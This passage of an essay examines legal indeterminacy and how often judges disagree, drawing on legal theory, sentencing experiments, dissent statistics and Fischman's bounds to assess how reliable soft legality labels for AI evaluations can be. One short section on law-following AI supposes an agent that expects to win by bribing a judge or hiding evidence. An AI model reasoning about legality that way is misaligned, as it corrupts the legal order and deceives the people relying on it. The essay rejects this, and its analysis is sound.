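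Competent lawyers can study the same materials for years and still disagree, with no way to prove who is right, so it is hard to see what makes one of them right. Dworkin replied that a claim can be true even if nobody can demonstrate it to everyone's satisfaction. He also argued that "there is no right answer" is itself a claim about the law and needs its own argument, so a labeller can't assume it just because the research was inconclusive. He accepted that two answers could tie, but expected ties to be rare in a legal system with so many statutes and precedents. That expectation is less convincing, since nobody has a way to count ties. Hart replied, in a postscript published after his death, that principles only postpone the moment when a judge has to make law, because in a hard case different principles support different results.

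Hart would say that a contested item has no correct label yet, while Dworkin would say that it has one that the labellers have not found, and no survey can resolve this disagreement.

### No answer, or an answer nobody can know

Leiter (1995), in *Legal Indeterminacy*, reports the legal theorist Ken Kress's terms for this difference. A question is metaphysically indeterminate if no answer is correct, and epistemologically indeterminate if nobody can be justified in saying which answer is correct. Chess offers examples of both. If two people finished a game a century ago and nobody recorded the result, the question of who won has an answer, but nobody can now find it. If they abandoned the game in an even position, there may be no answer to who would have won.

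Leiter argues that a case is truly easy only if it has an answer and people can be justified in identifying it. Etchemendy (2021), in *Legal Realism and Legal Reality*, similarly distinguishes the claim that legal questions have answers from the claim that lawyers can determine them. Both claims belong to the orthodox view of law that Holmes's successors attacked, and a critic can refute the second without refuting the first. Lipkin, a constitutional theorist, thinks that the limits of knowledge matter more to law than whether an answer exists, because they are closer to practical reasoning. Someone who has to act needs a justification, and a truth that nobody can know doesn't provide one.

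Lipkin seems right about the moment when the tester writes the label, because nobody can justify a flat "lawful" or "unlawful" then, whether or not the law has an answer. The difference matters later. If an answer exists, the tester might find it through further research or a better panel of lawyers, and a later ruling might show that the old label was wrong. If there was no answer, further research wastes money, and a later ruling creates an answer that did not exist on the date of the label. Disagreement between lawyers looks the same in both cases.

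### How much the law leaves open

Indeterminacy, as used here, is the share of cases in which the law does not require one particular result. Solum defines what this means for a single case by comparing two sets. One contains every result that a judge could imaginably order, however ridiculous, and the other contains only the results that can be squared with the legal materials as a whole. The law is determinate for that case if exactly one result can be squared with the materials, and indeterminate if every imaginable result can. It is underdeterminate if the materials rule out some results but leave more than one. (Read literally, Solum's definition of "underdeterminate" would include determinate cases too. Leiter's version adds the words "more than one".)

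The US Constitution requires a president to be at least 35. The legal scholar Girardeau Spann argued that even this rule is indeterminate, because a court could read it as a principle of maturity and allow a precocious 34-year-old to serve. Solum replied that the same principle would still exclude a very immature 11-year-old, so Spann had shown at most that the rule is less definite than it appears.

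A court has many more possible orders than a legality label has values, so the label depends on whether all the results the law allows favour the same side. Suppose a judge could order a scraper to pay anything between $1 and $50,000, but could not lawfully dismiss the claim. The law is underdeterminate about the payment, but "unlawful" is still true. If the judge could also dismiss the claim, the law does not settle the label, however many other results it rules out. This is close to one of Solum's definitions of a hard case, in which the legally acceptable results include a win for either side. Leiter complains that Solum makes far too much of the distinction between indeterminate and underdeterminate law, and for a yes-or-no label his complaint is persuasive. He argues that the legitimacy of courts is already in question once legal reasons leave more than one possible result.

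Leiter locates indeterminacy in what he calls the class of legal reasons, which has four components. The Perplexity case from the Ninth Circuit shows what each of them does:

- **Legitimate sources of law.** The judges used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren*.
- **Legitimate ways of getting rules from those sources.** They read "access" as entering a computer system or part of one.
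- **Legitimate ways of giving the facts legal significance.** They treated the assistant as a tool with which the user enters Amazon's computers.
- **Legitimate reasoning from the rules and facts to a decision.** If the user is the one who enters, Perplexity probably does not.

The class can fail to settle a case at any of these points. The sources may also contain conflicting rules. Solum repeats an example from Duncan Kennedy, a leading figure in critical legal studies. A contract change that adds to one side's obligations and gives that side nothing in return is unenforceable. But a judge may enforce the same change by finding that the parties implicitly cancelled the old contract and made a new one.

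Leiter's list of sources includes social policy and morality alongside statutes and court decisions. Hart and Dworkin were arguing in large part about how far morality belongs there. Counting morality as law may give more questions an answer, but Leiter warns that the broader the class of sources becomes, the more people can contest any particular answer. Dworkin's wider conception of law may therefore fill some gaps only with answers that nobody can confirm.

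Leiter also separates the reasons that justify a ruling from the causes that produce it. Legal reasons may permit either result while a judge's background or politics makes one very likely. A forecaster could then be 95% sure of the ruling even though the law required neither outcome. A confident forecast is therefore weak evidence that the law determined the outcome, and the predictability of courts is not enough to estimate how much law is indeterminate.

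### When the judge is unsure about the theory

Cox considers a judge who knows the facts, the law and the competing theories of judging, but isn't sure which theory is right. One of Cox's examples is Justice Antonin Scalia, who favoured originalism, the view that the Constitution keeps its original meaning. Scalia admitted that he might be "faint-hearted" about it in a difficult case, because he could not imagine upholding a law that imposed flogging.

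Cox argues that a judge who is unsure which theory is right should not simply follow the one she thinks most likely, because theories can also differ on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose she gives 60% probability to a theory on which the case is a close call, so a wrong decision does 1 unit of harm. She gives the other 40% to a theory that supports the opposite result and on which a wrong decision does 5 units of harm. Following the more likely theory has an expected harm of 0.4 × 5 = 2, while following the less likely one has an expected harm of only 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

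That arithmetic works only if the two theories measure losses in the same units. Cox treats finding a common unit as the hard part of the problem and offers no solution, and some moral philosophers doubt that one exists.

A labeller has an easier job than this judge, because the labeller only describes the law. Suppose one theory makes an action lawful and another makes it unlawful, and the labeller thinks they have a 60% and 40% chance of being correct. The probability that the law forbids the action is then 40%, however bad a mistake would be. Those consequences matter when an agent or a judge acts on the label. But the labeller should explain where the 40% comes from, because more research into the statute will not change it if the doubt is about how to read statutes in general.

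AI developers will also have to choose a method of legal interpretation. Lawfare's workshop report raises the question of whether a law-following AI should be a textualist, who goes by what the words mean, or a purposivist, who goes by what the law is for. Kolt and colleagues list the interpretive method as a design decision. If a developer builds a textualist agent and purposivists write the labels, some of its recorded violations will really be disagreements about interpretation. A label should therefore name the interpretive method when the answer depends on it.

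### Proposals for AI systems

O'Keefe and colleagues ask how an agent should decide whether an action would break the law. If it relied on its own reading of the legal materials, it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and acting on those could threaten the stability of the legal order. They find it more intuitively appealing for the agent to predict how a court would probably decide, because that ties the agent to a human authority. But some questions leave it with no court decision to predict, since many rules that bind the executive branch of the US government are unlikely ever to come before a court in a form that judges can decide. The problem is milder for scraping. Few website owners will ever sue, but a forecaster can still ask what a court would decide if one did.

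A prediction can also be accurate for the wrong reasons. An agent might expect to win because it could bribe a judge, hide evidence or talk the president into a pardon, and O'Keefe and colleagues do not want any of that to count towards legality. They compare the agent with a federal judge who has to apply state law when the state's own decisions are inconclusive. The judge makes an "Erie guess", named after a 1938 case, about how the state's highest court would rule, but may not take into account that the swing justice accepts bribes. This is a good model for labels, but it leaves some cases unclear. For example, a justice's well-known political leanings would also improve the forecast, though they are not a legal reason. Excluding more of these influences brings the label closer to what the law requires but makes it less useful as a forecast of real courts.

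An earlier proposal idealizes the court itself. O'Keefe (2022), in *Law-Following AI 1*, suggests that an agent that is unsure about an action should consult a legal adviser, human or automated. The adviser estimates the probability and cost of losing an idealized legal dispute. Everybody in this dispute knows all the relevant facts, the two sides have equal legal firepower, and procedural matters drop out. O'Keefe distinguishes this from what an actual court would rule, and thinks that the simulated dispute may be more convenient to work with. (Jurisdiction is among the details that the proposal ignores. That is safe if it means a court's power to hear the case, but a label still has to name the place whose law applies.)

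Basing labels on the idealized dispute prevents hidden evidence, unequal lawyers, owners who never sue and arguments about what happened from affecting the answer. It helps much less with a contested item, where the lawyers already agree on the facts. Two judges with perfect information can still differ over what "access" means, and the proposal does not specify whose judgement counts. If the tester stipulates a judge who always gets the law right, the idealized outcome is simply what the law requires, and the disagreement between Hart and Dworkin remains unresolved. If the tester uses real judges, the label is a forecast of how they would rule in unusually good conditions. The version with real judges seems more useful, because researchers can approximate it by giving judges or lawyers identical facts and strong arguments from both sides.

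Lawfare's report notes that prediction is not enough, because explanations play a crucial role in the legal system. Another lawyer can check a label that comes with reasons, but can do little with a forecast alone except wait for a ruling.

### What 0.7 means

A soft label records a probability or a distribution of answers instead of one answer. Suppose the label for a scraping job is 0.7 "unlawful". What that number means depends on the target:

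| Target | Meaning of 0.7 | How to check it | If the law has no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law requires | The labeller is 70% sure that the law forbids the action | No direct check; later rulings and better arguments are evidence | The number has nothing to be right about |
| What a court would decide | If somebody brought the case, a named court would rule against the scraper with 70% probability | Collect many 0.7 forecasts and see whether about 70% of the rulings go that way | It keeps its meaning |
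| What competent lawyers believe | 70% of them would call the action unlawful | Ask a large enough sample | It keeps its meaning |

If a labeller is certain that the law has no answer, the probabilities that it forbids the action and that it permits it are both zero. A label of 0.5 would be a mistake, because it means that the law has an answer and is equally likely to forbid or permit the action. A labeller who only suspects that there is no answer needs three numbers, such as 0.6 for "forbids", 0.2 for "permits" and 0.2 for "neither". Dropping "neither" and rescaling the rest would turn 0.6 into 0.75, which overstates the labeller's confidence that the law forbids the action.

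Before recording "neither", the labeller should check for a rule that breaks ties. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so an action may count as lawful even when the question of what a word in the statute means has no answer. Contract law has a similar rule of last resort, under which courts read ambiguous wording against the party that drafted it. For website terms, that is usually the website's owner. These rules do not settle every case, because judges also disagree about how ambiguous a text has to be before the rules apply.

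The percentage of lawyers who call an action lawful is meaningful even if there is no right answer, but it depends heavily on the question they are asked. In March 2018, a researcher could have asked tax lawyers whether Wayfair was breaking the law, whether the Supreme Court would rule against Wayfair, or whether the Court had decided *Quill* correctly. The same lawyers would probably have given three quite different percentages. If the researcher asks only "is this lawful?", each lawyer has to choose which question to answer, and the researcher can't tell afterwards which one they chose.

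## How often judges disagree when they decide the same case

Disagreement among judges limits how certain a label that forecasts a court's decision can be. If half of the judges who might hear a web-scraping case would rule for the website and half for the scraper, the best forecast before the court assigns a judge is a 0.5 probability that the website wins, however well the forecaster knows the law.

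Inconsistency is the probability that two randomly chosen judges would decide a randomly chosen case differently. Researchers can measure this directly by showing several judges the same material and counting how many pairs disagree. If 50 judges answer a yes-or-no question and split 45 to 5, about 18% of the pairs disagree. If they split 25 to 25, about 51% do, the maximum for 50 judges. Comparing judges' records is much less direct because the judges have decided different cases. For example, one asylum judge may grant far more claims than another, but they weren't deciding the same claims.

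### Fifty judges and twenty files

In the spring of 1974, 50 federal trial judges from New York, Connecticut and Vermont sentenced the same defendants on paper for *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974). Every week for six weeks, each judge received up to five presentence reports, in which a probation officer describes the crime and the defendant's background. The first 20 reports came from real and fairly ordinary cases, with the names and dates changed. No judge received a report on a defendant they had actually sentenced.

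In an extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to send the defendant to prison at all. Because one unusual judge in such a large group can prevent unanimity, Partridge and Eldridge also ignored the five harshest and five mildest sentences in each case. The judges who gave the remaining sentences still disagreed about prison in 12 cases. In a firearms case, at least half of the 44 judges whose sentences they ranked chose prison and at least 12 did not, so two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed about prison 40% to 50% of the time.

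Differences in how harsh judges are overall account for little of the spread. Almost every judge was harsher than most colleagues in some cases and milder in others. Judges with more years on the bench agreed with each other no more than newer judges did. *Are strict judges always strict?* (BI Norwegian Business School, 2026) describes new research that similarly found that a judge's strictness depends on the case. If legal labellers behave the same way, a tester can't fix their labels by correcting for each labeller's average strictness.

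In each of ten further files, Partridge and Eldridge varied one feature, such as whether the defendant had pleaded guilty or gone to trial, and sent each version to half the judges. The judges disagreed about how some of these features should affect a sentence, but settling those disagreements would have reduced the overall spread of sentences only slightly. This suggests that the spread came from many small differences in how the judges saw a whole case.

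Labelling an action lawful or unlawful is more like reaching a verdict than choosing a sentence, so these results carry over poorly to questions of legality. Federal judges in 1974 could choose from a wide range of lawful sentences, so a judge who imposed three years and one who imposed 20 could agree completely about the law. Partridge and Eldridge left out the few unlawful sentences, along with the answers of judges who said they needed more information.

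### Verdicts and statutes

Austin and Williams (1977) gave 47 Virginia judges short descriptions of five fairly minor criminal cases and asked for a verdict and a sentence in each. The judges agreed much more about verdicts than about sentences. In a burglary case, the proposed sentences ranged from 30 days in jail and a $100 fine to five years in prison.

The judges did disagree about one verdict, in the case of an 18-year-old woman whom police had arrested along with her boyfriend and several other people. Police had found marijuana at the scene but none on her. Of the 47 judges, 29 found her not guilty of possession and 18 found her guilty, so 48% of the pairs of judges disagreed. They all had the same facts but disagreed about whether those facts amounted to possession. The dispute over whether Perplexity's shopping assistant "accesses" Amazon's computers is of the same kind.

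Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), came closer still to a legality label. They asked 253 state judges, more than 200 lawyers, at least 250 law students and 800 members of the public whether somebody had violated a statute. Both of their problems turned on ambiguous wording:

- **Littering.** A law forbids depositing "junk" or "debris" in a wildlife preserve. The defendants left 400 refillable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. In one version they were aid workers leaving water for migrants, and in the other they were construction workers building a border fence.
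- **Disclosure.** A law makes it a crime for an official to "knowingly violate" a ban on disclosing confidential information about a private citizen. A police officer knew that the information was confidential but said he did not know about the ban. He had tipped off either a family-planning centre that gave information on abortion or a religious centre that advised against it.

The defendants' cause has no bearing on what either statute means, but it affected the public's answers. An average member of the public was 22 percentage points more likely to find a violation when that result suited their cultural outlook, with a margin of error of 6 points. For judges, the estimate was 5 points in the opposite direction, with a margin of 12, so it was not distinguishable from zero. The evidence was 20 times more consistent with no effect on judges than with a 10-point effect, but less than three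 times more consistent with no effect than with a 5-point effect, so a small bias remains possible. The same judges divided along cultural lines when asked about the risks of climate change and of legalizing marijuana, so whatever protected them from bias seems to work only on legal questions.

Kahan and colleagues describe the lawyers and judges as largely agreeing, which is true of the second problem, where 82% to 95% of lawyers found a violation, depending on their outlook and the version. In the littering problem, 25% to 40% of lawyers found one. If a third of lawyers call an action unlawful and the rest call it lawful, two randomly chosen lawyers disagree 44% of the time. More than 62% of judges found no violation in both versions, so fewer than 47% of pairs of judges disagreed, which still allows for a lot of disagreement. Even with politics taken out of the answers, there was plenty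 of disagreement about littering. Kahan and colleagues allow for this, because their theory predicts that judges will agree about which considerations count, even when they reach different results.

Of the experiments on judges described here, this one is the most relevant to labelling actions as lawful or unlawful, because its participants had fixed facts, a fixed statute and a yes-or-no question. But it used two problems that the researchers wrote to be ambiguous, so it can't show how common such ambiguity is. It is also weak evidence about rules that involve a value judgement, such as whether a pay cut was "unreasonable".

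### A weak precedent and a sympathetic defendant

A less reassuring result comes from *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016). The researchers gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international criminal tribunal. The briefs focused on one easily understandable legal issue. The researchers independently varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant facts that made the defendant more or less sympathetic. In a survey, law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more.

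The precedent had no detectable effect, but the share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

With about 16 judges on each side of a comparison, the experiment could easily miss an effect of 20 or even 30 points, so it does not show that judges ignore precedent. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, later tested 299 judges from seven countries with a similar appeal and precedents of varying strength. The effect of precedent was still barely detectable. They estimated that precedent had less effect than irrelevant facts about the defendant, and could rule out that it had much more. However, most judges are unfamiliar with international war-crimes appeals, and these precedents did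 not bind them as one from their own higher court would.

It is unclear why irrelevant facts influenced the judges here but not in the littering case. Judges may be less easily swayed when they apply ordinary domestic statutes. The experiments also tested different kinds of influence. Kahan and colleagues tested whether judges with opposing values would reach different decisions, whereas a sympathetic defendant can sway judges of every outlook in the same direction. This shared bias is harder for a tester to detect, because labellers who all lean the same way will agree with each other, and their agreement will look like reliability.

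In the website example, the company that wants the data could be a cancer charity or a spammer. That should not affect whether the scraping breaches the contract, but it might affect the labels, and the labellers' explanations would probably not reveal this. A tester can leave such details out, or give each version to half of the labellers and compare the results. In *Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning?*, Simon (2026) argues that much American judicial reasoning breaks the norms of principled legal reasoning. He also points out that judicial opinions are an ideal source of training material for AI systems. A model trained on those opinions would learn the reasons that judges gave, which may not be the reasons for their decisions.

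Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared how 31 federal judges and 91 students from elite American law schools decided the same case. The judges' decisions followed sympathy rather than the law, while the students' did the opposite. Students are therefore a poor choice for a tester who wants to forecast court decisions, but it is less clear which group is better for a tester who wants to know what the law requires.

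### Paper cases and real ones

All of these judges decided cases on paper, without seeing witnesses or hearing lawyers argue, and nobody went to prison or paid damages because of their answers. Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?*, doubt that laboratory studies based on written transcripts reveal much about real courts. They studied real felony cases that courts in Cook County, Illinois, had assigned to judges at random.

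Partridge and Eldridge considered this objection. Meeting the defendant might change a judge's sentence, but it would reduce disagreement only if it tended to make harsh judges milder and mild judges harsher, and they saw little reason to expect that. They worried more that a judge may take less care when nobody will serve the sentence. If so, the effect should be weaker when experienced judges decide familiar kinds of case. They looked at eight such cases, counting only judges with more than five years on the bench, and found about as much disagreement as before. They also noted that all the judges had read the same report. In real life, two probation officers might describe similar defendants differently, so the experiment had removed one source of disagreement.

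Their reply answers the objection about consequences better than the one about advocacy. A good lawyer can point out something that most judges would otherwise miss, and this could reduce disagreement between judges. But the judges in Spamann and Klöhn's study had written briefs, and irrelevant facts still seem to have influenced them. In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) reviewed experiments and field studies of real decisions, and found that factors outside the law influenced judges in both.

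The objection is weaker for legality labels than for courts. The experiments resemble labelling more than they resemble a trial, because a labeller also reads a short description, hears no advocates and affects nobody's liberty. If the label is meant to predict a court's decision, the objection mostly still applies, and the votes of judges who hear a real case together are better evidence.

### Dissent on real panels

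American appeals normally go to three judges, who read the same briefs and hear the same arguments. They rarely disagree in public. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) puts the dissent rate in the federal courts of appeals at under 3%. When a panel splits two to one, two of the three possible pairs of judges disagree, so by this measure two appeal judges would disagree in fewer than 2% of cases.

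That figure is almost certainly too low, because judges who disagree often keep quiet. A dissenter has to write an opinion that usually changes nothing in the case and that other courts rarely cite. The majority tends to write a longer opinion in reply, and the dissent can irritate colleagues with whom the dissenter will sit for years. Epstein, Landes and Posner call this reluctance "dissent aversion". They found fewer dissents in circuits with heavier caseloads and in circuits with fewer judges, where annoying a colleague matters more. Busy circuits may also get more routine appeals, but the law is unlikely to be clearer wherever there are fewer judges.

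Some of the agreement is genuine, because judges talk to each other and change their minds. A tester forecasting a panel's decision can count this as agreement, since discussion is part of how the panel decides. But three judges working separately might not have given the same answer.

Supreme Court justices dissent far more often. They decided 42% of cases unanimously in the 2024–25 term, according to Truscott and Feldman's *Download the SCOTUSblog Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that this was down from about half two years earlier and below the average of the past two decades. With eight cases left in the 2025–26 term, the Colorado broadcaster KRDO reported that the justices had decided 43% of 50 cases unanimously. KRDO expected the share to fall sharply because the last decisions of a term are rarely unanimous, but even if the justices had split over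 all eight, it would have fallen only to about 37%.

Most of these splits do not follow party lines. In 2024–25, the six Republican appointees outvoted the three Democratic appointees in only 9% of cases.

A court can be divided in most of its cases even though most pairs of its members usually agree. Epstein, Martin and Nelson calculated that the average Supreme Court justice was in the majority in 83% of argued cases in the 2024 term, and in 70% of the cases that were not unanimous. A typical divided case was therefore between 6–3 and 7–2. Half the pairs of justices disagree in a 6–3 decision, and 39% do in a 7–2 decision. Across all cases, including unanimous ones, two randomly chosen justices disagreed about a quarter of the time. This rate is a poor guide to how often judges disagree on ordinary legal questions, because the Court mostly picks cases that have already divided lower courts.

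The size of a panel also greatly affects how often it splits. The table assumes that judges vote independently and always record their disagreement. The first column is the share of all judges who would take the less popular view of a case.

| Share taking the minority view | Two judges disagree | Three-judge panel splits | Nine-judge court splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 14% | 37% |
| 10% | 18% | 27% | 61% |
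| 30% | 42% | 63% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | Over 99% |

A unanimous panel of three is weaker evidence of agreement among judges in general than it may seem. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the three appeal judges agreed that Amazon would probably lose. If 30% of all appeal judges would have sided with Amazon, a random panel would still have ruled unanimously for Perplexity about a third of the time, even if no judge were reluctant to dissent. For the same reason, researchers who turn panel votes into soft labels can't assume that a 3–0 vote means a probability of 1.

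A judge may dissent over the remedy, or over whether the court should hear the case at all, and judges who vote for the same result may disagree about whether the conduct was lawful. To use a vote as evidence for a yes-or-no label, the labeller has to read the opinions to find out what each judge thought about the particular action.

### When a case feels close

A tester who can afford only one lawyer per item might ask that lawyer how hard the question was, and treat "this is close" as a sign that other lawyers would split evenly. Researchers tested a very similar idea in two experiments published in 2026, one with laypeople and one with judges, by comparing people's ratings of how difficult a case was with how the whole group had voted.

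The more lopsided the vote, the easier people in the majority rated the case and the harder people in the minority rated it. Somebody who finds a case unusually hard may therefore be judging one that splits people evenly, or may hold a view that nearly everyone else would reject. Presumably people in a small minority find the case hard because they see some force in the argument that convinced the others.

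Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has 20 items on which lawyers would split evenly and 80 on which they would split 90 to 10. On the evenly split items, half of the lawyers say that the question is close. On the lopsided items, 10% of the majority and 70% of the minority say so, or 16% of all lawyers. A tester who asks one random lawyer about each item can expect to hear "close" about 10 times on evenly split items and about 13 times on lopsided ones. Hearing "close" therefore raises the probability of an even split from 20% to 44%, but a tester who recorded 0.5 every time a lawyer said it would be wrong more often than right.

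A lawyer's answer is also less trustworthy when the lawyer calls the case close. In the example, about a quarter of the lawyers who say "close" give an answer that nine out of ten of their colleagues would reject, compared with about 3% of those who don't. "Unlawful, but it's close" is therefore a reason to ask a second lawyer, who should not see the first one's answer.

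## What can be inferred when each case has only one judge

Most trial-court cases have only one judge. Court records show how often each judge rules for plaintiffs, but nobody knows how a different judge would have ruled in the same case. *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman 2014) works out how much researchers can still learn from such records. The method gives ranges instead of single figures, and some are very wide. The figures below come from the conference draft and may differ slightly from the published ones.

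The method works only if the court assigns cases to judges at random, so that every judge gets roughly the same mix.

### From approval rates to disagreement

Suppose Judge A would approve a share p of a set of claims, Judge B would approve a share q, and a share x would be approved by both. Then only A would approve p − x, only B would approve q − x, and they would disagree on p + q − 2x of the claims. We can find p and q from the records but not x, so we need to work out how large or small x could be.

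It can't be larger than the smaller of p and q. If it is that large, the judges disagree in |p − q| of the cases, the least the rates allow. It also can't be smaller than zero, or smaller than p + q − 1, because two shares that add up to more than 100% have to overlap. Putting those limits into the formula gives the most disagreement that the rates allow:

|p − q| ≤ disagreement ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q)

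If both judges approve half of all claims, the share on which they would disagree could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. They might approve the same half, approve opposite halves, or each decide at random. Many studies of judges report only the difference between approval rates, which would be zero in all three situations.

Fischman checked the bounds on two judges whose votes in the same cases are public. In the Supreme Court's 2000–2009 terms, Justice Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Those rates alone imply that they disagreed in at least 33% of cases and at most 91%. They actually disagreed in 41%, with Ginsburg casting the liberal vote in 37% of all cases and Thomas in 4%.

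The 4% of cases in which only Thomas was liberal account for the whole gap between the minimum and the true rate of disagreement. Each one adds a disagreement. It also requires one more case in which only Ginsburg was liberal, because otherwise their rates would differ by less than 33 points. The true rate is therefore higher than the minimum by twice 4%, or 8 points.

The minimum is exact if the more generous judge approves everything that the stricter one approves. Two such judges rank cases alike, from strongest to weakest, and differ only in where they draw the line. Economists call this monotonicity. How close real judges come to it depends partly on how the researcher codes the outcomes. Fischman gives the example of employment discrimination, where the judges least willing to help a typical plaintiff may be the most sympathetic to a white or male employee who claims reverse discrimination.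 If the researcher codes every win for an employee in the same way, these differences cancel out in the approval rates, and the minimum falls well below the true figure.

Splitting the cases into groups can narrow the range of possible disagreement rates. Suppose two judges each approve half of all claims, but one approves 80% of contract claims and 20% of privacy claims, and the other does the reverse. If the two kinds of claim are equally common, the pooled approval rates are consistent with the judges disagreeing on anywhere from 0% to 100% of claims. But within each group they must disagree on at least 60% of claims, so they must also disagree on at least 60% overall. Fischman shows that splitting never widens the range, although sometimes it makes no difference.

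With more than two judges, the method averages over all the pairs. Fischman imagines a court of seven judges who approve 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of claims. Two judges chosen at random must disagree in at least 21% of cases and can disagree in at most 50.5%. Disagreement is highest when approvals are spread as evenly as possible across claims, so that each claim would win over either two or three judges. Such a court would be unusual, because the number of judges in favour would differ by at most one between any two claims.

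Ranges this wide make it hard to tell whether a reform made judges more consistent. The ranges before and after the reform will usually overlap, so disagreement could have risen or fallen.

### Trading indeterminacy against error

We can't tell from inconsistency between judges which of them is right. Two judges who decide every case wrongly in the same way are perfectly consistent. If a third judge joins them and gets every case right, inconsistency rises and the error rate falls.

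Error is the share of cases decided against the result that the law requires. Measuring error or indeterminacy directly requires knowing the right answers, but Fischman found a way to infer something about the two together without knowing any.

Any theory of law divides the claims into a share r that must be approved, a share d that the judge may decide either way, and the rest, which must be refused. A judge who never errs approves all of the first group, none of the last, and any number of the open ones, so her approval rate lies between r and r + d. If a judge's approval rate p is below r, she has wrongly refused at least a share r − p of the claims. If it is above r + d, she has wrongly approved at least a share p − r − d.

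Nobody knows r, so Fischman assumes a value for d, tries every possible r, and keeps the one that makes the judges' average error smallest. The true error rate can't be lower than this minimum, whatever the law requires.

In the seven-judge court, suppose first that every claim has one right answer, so that d is zero. The most charitable assumption is then that the judge in the middle, at 30%, has the correct approval rate. The others are off by 20, 10, 5, 5, 20 and 30 points, which averages 12.9% over all seven judges. Now suppose instead that no judge ever errs. The range from r to r + d has to stretch from the strictest judge at 10% to the most generous at 60%, so at least 50% of the claims must be open. The same steps give the values in between:

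| Assumed share of open cases | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 1.4% |
| 50% or more | 0% |

Fischman calls a plot of these pairs the indeterminacy-error curve. People with opposite views of law can accept the same curve but focus on different points on it. Someone who agrees with Dworkin that every case has a right answer would look at the top row, and someone who agrees with Holmes that law is whatever courts will do would look at the bottom row.

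The error rates are only minimums. If every claim has a right answer, the records are also compatible with an error rate of 87%, because most of the judges could be wrong about most claims. Fischman finds such a high rate implausible in most applications, but says something similar could happen where the law is out of date or the legal system is unjust.

The method also counts only wrong results, so it does not record an error when a judge reaches the right result for a bad reason or orders the wrong remedy. Wrong results are the right errors to count for a label that records only "lawful" or "unlawful".

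### Asylum claims in New York

American immigration judges decide whether a person has a "well-founded fear of persecution" in their home country on grounds such as religion or political opinion. *Refugee Roulette*, a prominent 2007 study by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, documented large differences between these judges. Fischman applied the new method to government records from the same court system.

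To make the judges' caseloads comparable, the study used only Chinese asylum cases from the New York court in 2003. It excluded people who had claimed asylum as a defence against deportation, because many of them were in detention and the court may not have assigned their cases at random. That left 2,593 cases. Among the 27 judges who decided at least 50 of them, approval rates ranged from 2% to 89%. The rates were spread fairly evenly across that range, so the disparity was not due to a few outliers.

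Many studies drop asylum claims that the applicant abandoned or withdrew. Fischman counted them as refusals, because applicants gave up more often when they were assigned a judge who rarely granted asylum. Dropping those claims would have hidden part of the difference between judges.

Two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed about a randomly chosen claim between 28.8% and 51.7% of the time. If every claim had one right answer, the judges got at least 20% of them wrong. If 20% of the claims were open, they still got at least 10% wrong. They could have made no errors only if at least 84% of the claims were open. (The gap between the two extreme judges is 87 points. Fischman's figure is probably a little lower because he corrects for small samples.)

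Luck alone can make judges look different when each decides few cases. If two judges would both approve exactly half of all claims in the long run, and each decides 50, their recorded rates will typically differ by about 8 points. Without a correction, a researcher would take those 8 points as proof of disagreement. Fischman warns of a problem in how the draft computes its confidence intervals, but expects the correction to change little. With as many cases as the draft uses, luck adds far less uncertainty than not knowing how the judges' decisions overlap.

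These numbers don't apply directly to legality labels. Some of the judges probably disagreed about the law, because they read "well-founded" differently. Others may have disagreed about whether to believe the applicant, which can't happen when a test item stipulates its facts. An asylum officer had also already declined to grant these claims, so many of the clearest ones never reached the judges. Asylum is probably close to the worst case for consistency, but these were judges in a real legal system, all applying the same statute.

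### Do judges rank cases alike?

The figure of 28.8% is the true rate of disagreement only if all the New York judges ranked the claims in the same order. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide for researchers who study the effects of randomly assigned decision-makers, points out that records with one judge per case don't allow a direct test of this, but it describes an indirect check. Two judges who approve the same share of cases and rank them alike would approve the same cases if given the same caseload. The people whose cases they decide should then fare equally well afterwards, on average. A clear difference would be evidence that the judges rank cases differently (or that assignment wasn't random), but finding no difference proves little.

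Panels allow a direct test, because several judges vote on the same case. Sigstad, in *Monotonicity among Judges*, the research behind the article from BI Norwegian Business School, looked for votes that break the usual order. This happens when a judge who is generally lenient votes for the prosecution while a generally stricter colleague votes for the defendant. Among cases that divided the judges, at least one pair broke the order in 35% of cases at the São Paulo Appeal Court, 49% at Brazil's Superior Court and 42% at the US Supreme Court. (The Superior Court figure rests on only 76 cases, and the other two on well over a thousand each.)

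These breaks weaken the lower bound less than the number of affected cases suggests, because a case is counted even if only one of its many pairs of judges breaks the order. Five judges form 10 pairs, and nine judges form 36. In the cases with a break, an average of 2 pairs broke the order in São Paulo and 3.3 in the US Supreme Court. Across all the divided cases, that is roughly 7% of pairs in São Paulo and 4% in the US. Each break adds two disagreements, as with Thomas and Ginsburg, so the true disagreement was about 14 percentage points above the minimum in São Paulo and about 8 above it in the US.

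If New York's asylum judges broke the order about as often as judges did in the criminal cases, two of them would have disagreed on around 35% to 45% of claims. This is a rough guess, because asylum records lack this information and the estimate relies on a pattern from criminal cases instead. But it suggests that the true rate of disagreement is usually above the minimum and closer to it than to the maximum.

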